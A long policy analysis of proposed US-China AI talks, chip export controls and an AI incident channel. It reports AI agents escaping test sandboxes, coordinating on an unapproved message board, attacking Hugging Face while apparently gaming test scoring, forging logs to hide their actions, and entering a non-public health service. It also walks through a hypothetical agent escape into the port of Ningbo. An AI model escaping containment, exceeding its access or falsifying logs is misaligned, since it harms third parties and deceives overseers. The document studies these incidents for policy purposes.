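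Officials often use Yuyuantantian to signal their thinking, according to Perfil, so the post deserves some attention. But Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York three weeks later, although the United States had introduced no new rules. Either Beijing had never adopted the condition, or it did not regard a first session as "substantive". Chinese officials themselves have reportedly said, more mildly, that the United States may regulate its most advanced models too little.

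That point is sound as a comparison of laws. China has binding rules for public AI services, while Trump's June order leaves testing before release up to the companies. Zhao points out that Chinese regulators can also investigate how a company trained the model behind a service. To support the stronger demand, Beijing would have to show that its rules restrain dangerous abilities in practice. The best evidence would be a case in which the regulator delayed a frontier model or had it changed because of its hacking abilities.

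Chinese companies did hold back chatbots for months in 2023, but they were waiting for the regulator to finish its rules on generative AI. A better test came in August 2026, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a test sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about the escape. Chinese officials would have a stronger case for asking Washington to regulate more if they explained what they did after it.

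A limit that is equal on paper can also bind one country more than the other. If both countries agreed to delay any model whose cyber capabilities passed a certain level, the limit would at first bind mostly American laboratories, because they would reach that level sooner. If they instead capped the compute that any company could use at today's highest level, American companies would keep more or less what they have, while Chinese companies would remain short of chips. Beijing would have good reason to like the first rule and reject the second, so a serious Chinese proposal would have to specify what the two sides should limit.

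Americans disagree on how to reply. Amodei accepts that China must eventually join in pacing, but argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He also proposes putting independent evaluators inside laboratories while they train their models. This is not law in the United States, and China has proposed nothing as intrusive for its own companies. Trump played down calls for his government to slow AI, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". His administration's answer to the demand for equal limits is, in effect, few limits for anyone. Beijing has partly gone along with this, signing the Carolina Principles within days of the Yuyuantantian post.

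### A shortage of compute

The claim that a chip shortage would make laboratories less careful is the least developed of the three, and is mostly inferred from what Chinese writers have said about supply chains. TC260 treats losing access to chips as a safety risk. The Global Times commentary argued that shutting China out of the global AI industry would raise the cost of trial and error and the danger of losing control. Neither explains how a shortage would make a laboratory less careful.

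The most likely explanation is that safety work competes with training for the same chips. To find out whether a model deceives its testers, engineers have to run it many times on long tasks and repeat the tests after each change to the model. A laboratory with few chips will be tempted to skip some of these tests and start training the next model.

There is some evidence that scarcity encourages shortcuts. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a former AI researcher at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, who said that shortages of chips and good data had led some laboratories to distil from Anthropic's Claude models "just to be fast", without building their own infrastructure. The researcher was describing a shortcut in development, and did not say that anyone had cut safety tests.

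Scarcity may also make Chinese models less dangerous. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, an American research institute, told The Cipher Brief that chip shortages lead Chinese firms to concentrate on cheaper, less capable models. Such models would need less testing for dangerous abilities. Settling the matter would require data on how much compute Chinese laboratories used for safety before and after the restrictions tightened, and how much American laboratories use. If American companies, which have plenty of chips, don't devote a larger share of their compute to safety than Chinese ones do, giving China more chips might simply produce more powerful models.

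The other half of the claim, that a country short of compute has less reason to accept limits, is more convincing. A country that is behind has to worry that any agreement will keep it there. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, described the pressure to keep up in a personal blog post, which Zhang (2026) translates in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He wrote that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race", because other companies would keep developing models if he held back. He particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu speaks only for himself, and he blames competition in general, not chip restrictions. Still, if many Chinese engineers feel as he does, an American appeal for restraint will persuade few of them.

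Restrictions could also reduce Washington's leverage over time. A commentary from the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington warned that the restrictions might spur China to build a self-sufficient AI industry, which would make it harder for the two countries to manage the technology together. An offer of American chips would then win fewer concessions.

Washington's best reply is that China's chip shortage is partly Beijing's own choice. According to Brookings, an American research institute, none of the approved H200 chips had reached a Chinese company by mid-May 2026, because Beijing objected to the purchases. Chinese officials have reportedly told laboratories to run their models on Chinese chips, while considering whether to allow the H200 for advanced research. Much safety testing consists of running a finished model, so laboratories could presumably do a fair amount of it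 on the chips they have.

Beijing can also answer that officials who fear Washington will cut off supplies again have a reason to refuse a second-tier chip today and push companies toward Chinese suppliers. That would be a sensible industrial policy, but it weakens the claim that the restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with too little compute for safety, since Beijing has been willing to give up some compute for independence.

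### What Beijing wants from the talks

Besides prestige, Chinese officials had another reason to treat the AI talks as a major result of the September summit. They increasingly feared that someone would use Mythos against China, according to the Bloomberg article carried by Perfil. They also asked why Anthropic denied China access to the model for ordinary purposes. On 13 September, State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned that advanced American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on, The Standard reported. If Chinese experts cannot examine these models themselves, a regular meeting with American officials at least gives Beijing a chance to ask about them.

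The worry about weak American regulation also gives Beijing a reason to want the incident channel. Beijing cannot inspect OpenAI or Anthropic, and the US government may not inspect them closely either, so the channel may be Beijing's best chance of hearing about an escaped American agent in time.

Beijing also wants a say in the rules. On 15 September Guo said that "no single country or enterprise can develop effective solutions on its own", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Beijing prefers to work through the United Nations, but bilateral talks also let China talk directly with the country whose companies lead the field. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters because it shows a "green light from the top in China". Chinese experts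 and companies could then join practical exchanges knowing that their leaders approved.

China Daily supported the planned talks even in the editorial that mocked the American companies. It urged the two countries to cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", which is close to Washington's case for discussing incidents separately from chips. Beijing then agreed to the AI Dialogue with chips off the agenda. In November, China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the remote-access rule, Global Times reported, but Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety when he met Trump that week.

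## Views outside the two governments

People outside the two administrations who follow the AI Dialogue disagree about how Beijing would use the talks and whether they should cover chips, but few think American and Chinese officials should refuse to speak at all. Some members of Congress and analysts expect Beijing to exploit the talks. Others would use chips to bargain for Chinese commitments on safety, while several specialists want a modest technical exchange that continues regardless of what happens to the chip export restrictions.

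### The case for distrust

Much of the distrust dates from the Geneva meeting of May 2024, where the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, thinks this was typical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May 2026 summit, he argues that Beijing uses safety dialogues to try to get the technology it needs to catch up. He also expects Chinese leaders to treat any limit on their models as a form of arms control, which Chinese military strategists have called a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages.

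Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor in May that a dialogue would probably involve stolen intellectual property and that he wasn't sure China was "a trustworthy partner". Others worry that Beijing will present itself as weak to win concessions. According to the Los Angeles Times, the US government now believes that its agreements with China on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, and on cybersecurity under President Obama, put American companies at a disadvantage.

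These fears apply only partly to the AI Dialogue in its current form. Neither side concedes anything by agreeing to exchange views, and the talks do not involve sharing model parameters. Officials who describe how laboratories test their models could still reveal sensitive information, so Blumenthal's warning applies more to Bessent's proposed exchange on testing than to the incident channel.

Beijing would also gain little by stalling while the restrictions stayed in force. It would gain more if Washington postponed new ones to avoid a quarrel, as the Commerce Department may have done with the Entity List. Any such restraint has since ended. By 24 November the United States had added Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies to the list, according to the Chinese business magazine Caixin.

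Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, thinks America would lose more by staying out of the talks than by joining them. She told an Asia Society audience in July that talking is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Without it, she said, they would be less able to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. Chinese officials could make the same argument for attending. But her argument does little to recommend the talks to Beijing, since it shows that some Americans hope to learn where China is weak.

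Much of the opposition in Congress is to bargaining over chips, not to the dialogue itself. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes a news conference during Xi's September visit at which Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress should set chip policy through legislation instead of leaving it to talks with China. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who stood beside them, had told Semafor in May that he was open to a dialogue on AI. He has also co-sponsored a bill to tighten controls on chipmaking tools and, like the administration, sees no contradiction between dialogue and export controls.

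### Easing the restrictions in return for a deal

Sebastian Mallaby, the journalist who called the restrictions an act of aggression, supported them in 2023. He now thinks they have failed, since they have slowed China a little without keeping powerful AI out of its hands. In an interview with The Wire China shortly before the May summit, he outlined a possible exchange:

- Both governments would review advanced models before release and control how companies release them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.
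- Neither country would allow open-weight versions of such models.
- Washington would remove or loosen the chip restrictions as a "sweetener", if the deal needed one. Until then Mallaby would leave them in place.

Mallaby separates the danger that China will use AI against America from the danger that criminals and terrorists will obtain it. During the Cold War, he argues, deterrence addressed the Soviet threat, while a separate non-proliferation regime kept nuclear weapons from terrorists. Washington made those deals with a government it did not trust. If a Chinese company published a Mythos-level model as open weights, anybody could download it, and neither government could get it back.

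His interviewer asked why Washington should give anything up for this, since Chinese leaders might restrict such a model anyway to protect their own networks. Mallaby replied that they might restrict it at home but let companies export open-weight versions, which would mostly destabilise Western systems. That is possible, though a model that anyone can download abroad would be hard to keep out of China.

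Mallaby does not specify which chips Washington would release, or how either government would check the other's reviews. The ban on open weights would be much easier to monitor than the reviews, because open weights have to be published. American officials would have difficulty telling whether a Chinese ministry had reviewed a model properly or approved it as a formality.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment objects to any trade of safety for chips. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that a government cannot make AI safe as "a half-hearted concession" to another country, because the problem keeps changing and requires sustained effort. If Chinese officials only want such a trade, he would walk away. His objection is convincing against a promise to test models carefully, which officials can formally keep while learning nothing. It is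 weaker against a promise not to publish a model, which a company can keep without any enthusiasm.

Timing is also a problem because Washington cannot take chips back once Chinese companies have them, while Beijing could allow open-weight releases again the following year. Washington could reduce this risk by delivering chips in stages or by letting the companies rent compute, which it could cut off, although the remote-access rule works against renting.

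Congress might also limit what a president can offer. Roll Call describes two bipartisan bills that Republicans had agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. One would require advanced chips to have location tracking. The other would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking tools to Chinese manufacturers. Location tracking could make a chip sale safer by showing whether the buyer had passed the chips on, but it wouldn't show what anyone had trained on them. Senior lawmakers from both parties were still pressing for tighter controls in November, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026), so a president who loosened controls would face opposition in Congress.

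### Tightening them first

McGuire would use chips as leverage in the opposite way. He wants a dialogue limited to safety and a "maximum pressure" campaign to close the gaps that still let Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips. He estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. He thinks much tighter controls could extend the US lead to between 18 and 24 months.

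McGuire expects that a gap that large would lead Chinese leaders to see American models as a serious danger to their own security, and to accept limits on both countries in order to restrain the United States even modestly. They would also be more likely to keep the agreement, because they would fear that Washington would use its better models to detect cheating and retaliate.

McGuire explains better than Mallaby why Beijing might keep its word, but his plan depends on Chinese leaders responding to pressure by negotiating. They might instead put everything into catching up, as they have already done with domestic chips. He also says that China would be more willing to accept limits when it has little leverage, but that is when Washington would have the least reason to accept any itself. Chinese officials would probably doubt that an American government two years ahead would give up part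 of a lead it had worked hard to build.

His account of verification is also incomplete. He says that any agreement today "would be impossible to verify", but expects better American models to detect violations later. He doesn't explain how a model would reveal what a Chinese laboratory was training in its own data centre. Presumably American intelligence agencies would have to use it to help them break in, and a treaty probably couldn't include that method.

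Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) reject both kinds of bargaining in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They argue that McGuire is wrong to treat the dialogue as a step toward arms control. They would also leave open-weight models alone, apart from discussing how to make them more secure. Chinese companies release almost all their models openly, so Beijing would see pressure to stop doing so as an attempt to hold them back. Washington would also be asking for a restriction that it does not impose on American companies.

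### Amodei's plan and its timetable

Dario Amodei wants to keep the chip restrictions and eventually reach an understanding with China, but he does not propose trading one for the other. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps. First, independent evaluators would have access much like that of employees, a step Anthropic has committed to. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

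According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei also wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. His company, Anthropic, credits American export controls with defending democracies' lead in compute and says democracies should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

Amodei argues that a large lead gives American laboratories room to slow down. He thinks that slowing progress by a year or two, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Of the leads McGuire estimates, one of 18 to 24 months would give American companies roughly enough time to slow down that much alone without falling behind, but one of eight months would not.

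The timetable fits less well. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines, but he expects the restrictions to take three to five years to widen the lead significantly. During that first year, companies could slow down only as much as today's lead allows, unless China slowed down too. He does say that the steps need not come strictly in order, and his own timetable is a good reason to start talks with Beijing early.

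In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argues that Amodei may make cooperation on AI harder by calling China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci accepts that the case for export controls may be sound, but would begin with what the US and China both stand to lose, drawing on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between Washington and Moscow, which Amodei also mentions.

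### A narrow technical channel

Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make its own models safer because it thought this necessary for its own security, whatever the other did. Officials would meet to compare methods and learn what the other side was doing. A Chinese official's claim to take a danger seriously would be weak evidence, but an American expert could tell from detailed questions whether anyone had worked on it.

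Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at Carnegie, would begin with how to test models for extreme risks. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) rejects any "chips for safety" deal and any grand bargain to end the competition. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the meetings should not be a negotiation. They add a condition Beijing would like, that American officials not use safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do, since that is the aim of the export controls.

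McGuire would put much the same subjects on the agenda as Sheehan and Singer, and would also keep chips off it. They disagree about what Washington should do outside the talks. Sheehan and Singer could accept today's chip export restrictions, whereas McGuire regards a dialogue without tighter ones as largely useless.

Opponents of the talks worry about what Chinese experts would learn. Sheehan's answer is to compare how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. If it would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, but the comparison helps to sort the proposals:

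| What officials might discuss | What it could give away | Who would share or withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| How to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave before release | Little, if the discussion stays with methods | Singer would share it |
| How to keep a model inside its test environment | Probably little, since the main benefit is control | MacCarthy and Schonander would share it |
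| A test for one dangerous ability, such as discovering new pathogens | Possibly a lot, because a test can show how to build the ability | Sheehan would share it only where safety clearly gains more |
| How testers prompt a model to disclose sensitive data | A method of attack | Singer would withhold it |
| Specialist biological knowledge that developers feed into a model | Possible help in making a weapon | Singer would withhold it |

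Tests of cyber capabilities would be among the hardest to share, because a test in which a model tries to break into a realistic copy of a bank's network also gives its recipients a training exercise. Sharing access to the models themselves is harder still. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems. It grew to include 150 organisations in 15 countries, but no Chinese organisations. MacCarthy and Schonander favour keeping model access off the agenda. They quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who called such access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

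Triolo wants the governments to go beyond exchanging methods and set up a crisis management mechanism with red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much for the next phase. However, the red lines would give the incident channel a list of events to report, which the September texts lack.

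### Who would do the work

A narrow channel needs people who understand the models and have the authority to act. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing that draws on Triolo's work, identifies an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. In Washington, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing frontier models, but it cannot stop a release and depends on voluntary agreements with laboratories. In April, its new head lost his job after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out Trump's order. China also lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

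The Geneva talks failed partly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent foreign policy officials. Bessent and He Lifeng are better matched, but having them lead the talks does not put more people in charge who can test a model.

The briefing suggests that nuclear, biological and chemical risks might be an easier place to start than cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are more awkward to discuss because American officials accuse China of carrying them out. Neither government wants outsiders to get help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has run classified tests of Anthropic's models since April 2024. Even so, the analysts expect a working process to take at least a year or two.

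Track II talks can help prepare for official talks. Participants do not speak for their governments, so they can test ideas that officials could not yet put forward. Craig Mundie's approaches to Chinese counterparts in the group he co-chairs show how this can contribute to official talks. But participants can't promise that either government will act.

Another unofficial dialogue, on AI and national security, has lasted seven years. R. David Edelman, a participant, discussed it with Ryan Hass in Brookings' *From Geneva*, along with shared concerns over AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. The dialogue began before the sweeping chip restrictions of 2022 and continued after they took effect. Sheehan would use Track II, as such unofficial talks are known, for the less sensitive subjects and leave the rest to officials.

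### Rules that apply to both

In *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), Imran Khalid proposes that the two governments agree on which kinds of civilian infrastructure are off limits, and on what each should do when an AI system does something that neither government ordered. He warns that the American complaint about distillation could spoil a meeting on problems the two countries share.

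Khalid points to a 2025 case in which Anthropic said that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used Claude to automate spying on about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the operation itself, and export controls played no part. Khalid argues that rules on what AI companies must detect, record and report might have helped. He adds that the National Security Agency was reportedly preparing Mythos for offensive cyber operations, which makes it hard for Washington to ask China to forgo such a model. A rule limiting which targets may be attacked would avoid that problem, since both countries could keep the capability. But because governments rarely admit to breaking into targets such as power grids, each country would have to trust the other not to use the capability secretly.

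Many Democrats in Congress also want more than an exchange of views. In September, 29 House members wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio asking for shared standards, red lines and a crisis channel, according to *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026), from the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common rules for testing and to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems. A pause would be the hardest of these proposals to verify, because training happens inside data centres and leaves much less public evidence than releasing a model does.

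The legal scholar Gilad Abiri made a more modest case for rules in Caixin on 24 November. He argued that an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. This would go further than Bessent, who has so far proposed only that each side describe its tests.

### The facts in dispute

Mallaby's estimate of today's gap, six months, is close to McGuire's eight, but they disagree about how it will change. According to Mallaby, McGuire argues that the chip shortage will hurt China more as models need more compute, especially if American companies make distillation harder by restricting access to their models. If the gap stays at about six months despite the export restrictions, Washington would give up less by trading them away. McGuire's plan looks better if the gap widens, although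 he would still have to show that China negotiates when it is further behind.

It is also unclear how much Chinese leaders care about safety. Mallaby had about 30 conversations on AI during eight days in China and found that people raised safety without prompting. However, his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in doing anything except accelerating. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab has developed tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the results as similar to his company's. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers care about safety, but weaker evidence about the officials who would have to delay a release. It would be more informative to see whom Beijing sends to the next session and whether they ask about safety tests or about tariffs.

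Another dispute is over how much Beijing wants American chips. McGuire says Chinese firms depend heavily on them. Khalid thinks Beijing has already chosen self-sufficiency, and cites its refusal of the H200. Both could be right if Chinese leaders would still accept the best chips, but then a US offer would have to include the chips Washington least wants to sell.

Nobody has shown how either government would verify a promise about the other country's unreleased models. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do it in principle, but Beijing would have to let people whom Washington trusts into Chinese laboratories, and American companies would have to accept people whom Beijing trusts.

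## Can AI-directed cyberattacks be reported through the channel?

A warning about an incident needs less trust than a promise about unreleased models, because the government that receives it can check part of it. If Washington told Beijing that American agents had got into a Chinese company's servers, Chinese engineers could inspect them. The incident channel might therefore work between governments that would never let each other's inspectors into a laboratory. But a government has to want to send the warning, and that depends a lot on who was behind the attack.

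An AI-directed cyberattack can come from a developer's own AI agents acting without authorization, from criminals misusing a model, or from a government using a model against another country. Governments have good reason to report accidental attacks by agents, mixed reasons to report criminal ones, and almost no reason to report their own.

### Agents that escape their developer

The best-documented accident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and data. It happened while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computers. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how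 the test was scored. According to The Korea Times, they also forged logs to hide what they had done.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack for at least four days before OpenAI, the company that could explain it, linked it to its agents.

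If agents like these broke into a Chinese company, the US government would have good reason to tell Beijing, because Chinese officials could otherwise wrongly think it had ordered the attack. Industry analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission would likely trigger a notice (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The developer has more to lose, since it would have to admit the accident to its own government, which would then tell a rival.

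Some accidents are also easy to dismiss as harmless. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records, EconoTimes reported. If the database had belonged to a Chinese ministry, an American official could have accurately called the incident a minor fault in a training exercise, and a Chinese official could have accurately called it an intrusion into the state's computers.

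### Criminals with commercial models

In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team reported that a Russian-speaking attacker seeking money had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries in a little over five weeks. Amazon thought the attacker was one person or a very small group with limited technical skill, and that AI had written tools that would normally take a team of developers. The case is a borderline example of an AI-directed cyberattack, because a person still directed much of the work.

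Neither Washington nor Beijing would be admitting wrongdoing by reporting a case like this, and companies in both countries could be among the victims. It is less clear who should send the notice, since Bessent would have each government report on its own country's models. If a criminal in a third country used one American model and one Chinese model, each government would have half the evidence, which might not look serious on its own.

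*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way round this. It proposes criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and tests them on ten cases. One criterion groups incidents that share a root cause, so that many small ones can count as a large one. EU rules already require banks and other financial companies to group computer failures this way. Grouping would help with accidents too. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in the spring, entered the Australian service in June and attacked Hugging Face in July. An official who looked at each case alone might not have escalated the first two.

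Grouping works only if someone sees all the pieces. In a criminal case, the two governments would often have to share information before either knew there was anything to report. Police already exchange this kind of evidence, but slowly. Governments also sometimes protect criminals who are useful to them, and a ministry that occasionally hires a hacking group will not want to explain its methods to the other side.

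### State hackers

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude in the 2025 spying campaign that Imran Khalid cites. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group. In a report that November, Anthropic said the group had roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, closed the accounts and told the victims and the authorities.

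Most of what is publicly known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which published little of the technical evidence outsiders would need to check who was responsible. Beijing denies sponsoring hackers. But even if Anthropic is right, it is unclear who would have notified whom. Claude is an American model, so under Bessent's formula Washington would have had to warn Beijing about an attack by hackers Beijing sponsored.

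One of the ten cases Gomez and colleagues examined was AI-assisted, state-sponsored espionage. It met their criteria for immediate escalation and was one of their clearest results. However, they were testing whether an incident is serious enough for an international response, not whether the government behind it would admit to it.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* would exclude attacks that the two governments blame on each other, leaving them to be handled elsewhere. Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, proposed the voluntary channel after the May 2026 summit. It would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by people who do not work for a state. Melanie Sisson of Brookings includes deliberate attacks as one of two categories of incident, alongside accidents in AI research, VOA reported. Elmgren and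 Koh's design is better, because China would deny an American accusation of spying, and after a few such exchanges the Chinese staff might read the other messages less carefully.

The exclusion is a serious drawback for Washington, because state hackers are a large part of its concern. TeamT5, a Taiwanese cybersecurity company, found that Chinese state-sponsored groups more than doubled the number of their attacks by using open models to do repetitive tasks and write scripts, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, called DeepSeek "the AI of choice for Chinese hackers" because it is fairly powerful and has few safeguards against hacking. These findings come from a single company that sees only some of the attacks, and the rise could have other causes as well.

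If TeamT5 is broadly right, detection will also get harder. Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 because the hackers sent their requests to Anthropic's servers. DeepSeek publishes its models as open weights, so a hacker can run a copy on private machines and leave DeepSeek no record of the attack. DeepSeek could not report such an attack even if Beijing ordered it to. The same is true when the attackers are criminals, or when they use an American open-weight model.

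### An invented accident at a port

The channel is best suited to reporting accidents. Suppose an American laboratory is testing its newest model's hacking skills, and on a Friday night 300 agents get out of the test environment. By Saturday morning they are inside the servers of a Chinese company that schedules containers at the port of Ningbo. They copy passwords, alter logs and overload the scheduling system. Nobody is hurt, but ships wait nine hours and the port loses the equivalent of $20 million.

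In this scenario, the port company notices the attack on Saturday, when the cranes stop. The laboratory notices on Tuesday, which would be quick compared with the Hugging Face case. No federal law specifically requires the laboratory to report the attack to the federal government. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that some states have passed reporting laws but that two federal bills have stalled in Congress. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, leading AI companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but not to report them to a regulator or to do so by any deadline. The administration's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on a reporting system, but it is not a regulator and cannot make companies use one.

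So on Tuesday the laboratory's lawyers decide whether to tell the White House about Ningbo. Triolo told VOA that both governments need to require such reports at home before they can agree on when to warn each other. The *Straits Times* article *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* lists the absence of private companies among the reasons to doubt the channel.

The Chinese government may have trouble getting a report of the break-in to the channel. The port company will report it to some authority, but Lee and Hedlin describe oversight of AI as divided among the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission, the science ministry and others. Someone would have to realise that a problem with container schedules should be reported to Washington through the AI channel. Neither government has said who handles the channel on either side.

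Meanwhile, Chinese investigators trying to work out who did it find traffic from rented American servers, hundreds of intruders working at once, and forged logs. An escaped swarm could leave these traces, but so could criminals or an American military unit preparing to disable a port in a war over Taiwan. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that a technical event might be mistaken for an attack because the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice or responding. Only the laboratory's records can show who was responsible, and in this example nobody in Beijing knows they exist.

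American officials would want to check the laboratory's account before repeating it. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models at about $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The centre might have two or three people available to read the records of 300 agents.

### Does it reach the threshold?

Officials then have to decide whether Ningbo is serious enough to report. Bessent's test of national security does not settle the question, and The Straits Times noted that he had not explained how the system would work. UDN described the channel as being for major AI emergencies, but the official texts have only "incidents". Existing laws and expert proposals offer more definite thresholds, and they would give quite different answers:

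| Threshold | Where it comes from | The port accident |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gets into computers in either country without permission | Triolo, in VOA | Reportable as soon as the laboratory finds out |
| The developer has lost control of the model | Gomez and colleagues | Reportable at once, whatever the damage |
| Losses above €100,000, or an outage of more than 24 hours | EU rules for financial companies | Reportable on cost, once someone has added up the losses, but not on duration |
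| Serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutting down | Kyle Chan, in VOA | Arguable |
| Danger to life or property that requires an urgent, large-scale response | Elmgren and Koh | Probably not reportable once the port reopens |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | SB 53, California's law on frontier models | Not reportable |

A threshold that depends on damage is hard to apply when the laboratory knows that its agents escaped but cannot see what they did in Ningbo, and the port company knows the damage but not the cause. Gomez and colleagues found this problem in both the EU's AI Act and SB 53, which mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. They propose that some events be reported even if nobody has found harm, as the World Health Organization requires for a single case of smallpox. This would apply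 when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is otherwise likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

Ningbo clearly meets the first and last of these conditions, and on Friday night nobody could have ruled out the second. Triolo's threshold would be the simplest to apply, because the laboratory can check its own logs to see whether an incident meets it. It would also produce more notices, perhaps a great many if agents often stray onto foreign websites without doing anything there. To limit the number, the governments could ask for an urgent notice only when the developer had lost control, and for a monthly list of the other incidents. They would then use the extent of the damage to decide how senior an official to notify. Sisson thinks both presidents should be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems.

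### The notice and the reply

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group of leading AI developers, distinguishes incident reporting from informal information sharing. A report is formal, follows a particular event that meets defined criteria, usually goes one way, and is normally based on a law, an order or an agreement. The planned channel is based on an agreement but has no defined criteria for which events to report. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" because they want the exchange to stay voluntary.

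Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must file full incident reports covering the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective action and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They have between 2 and 15 days to report an incident, depending on its severity, and must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The agents in the Ningbo case needed only one night, so even a two-day deadline would be slow.

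A report like that would also tell Beijing a great deal:

- The chain of events would show which software flaw the agents used. If nobody had repaired it, Chinese hackers could use it against American companies that run the same software.
- The model's part would reveal that the laboratory had an unreleased model capable of such an attack, perhaps months before its competitors knew.
- The gap between Friday's escape and Tuesday's discovery would show how loosely the laboratory watches its agents.
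- If an American intelligence agency had spotted the agents before the laboratory did, the notice might reveal that the agency was already watching the port's network.

Beijing would face the same losses if it sent a notice, and would also have to disclose information about Chinese laboratories that it may not want the US Commerce Department to have. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

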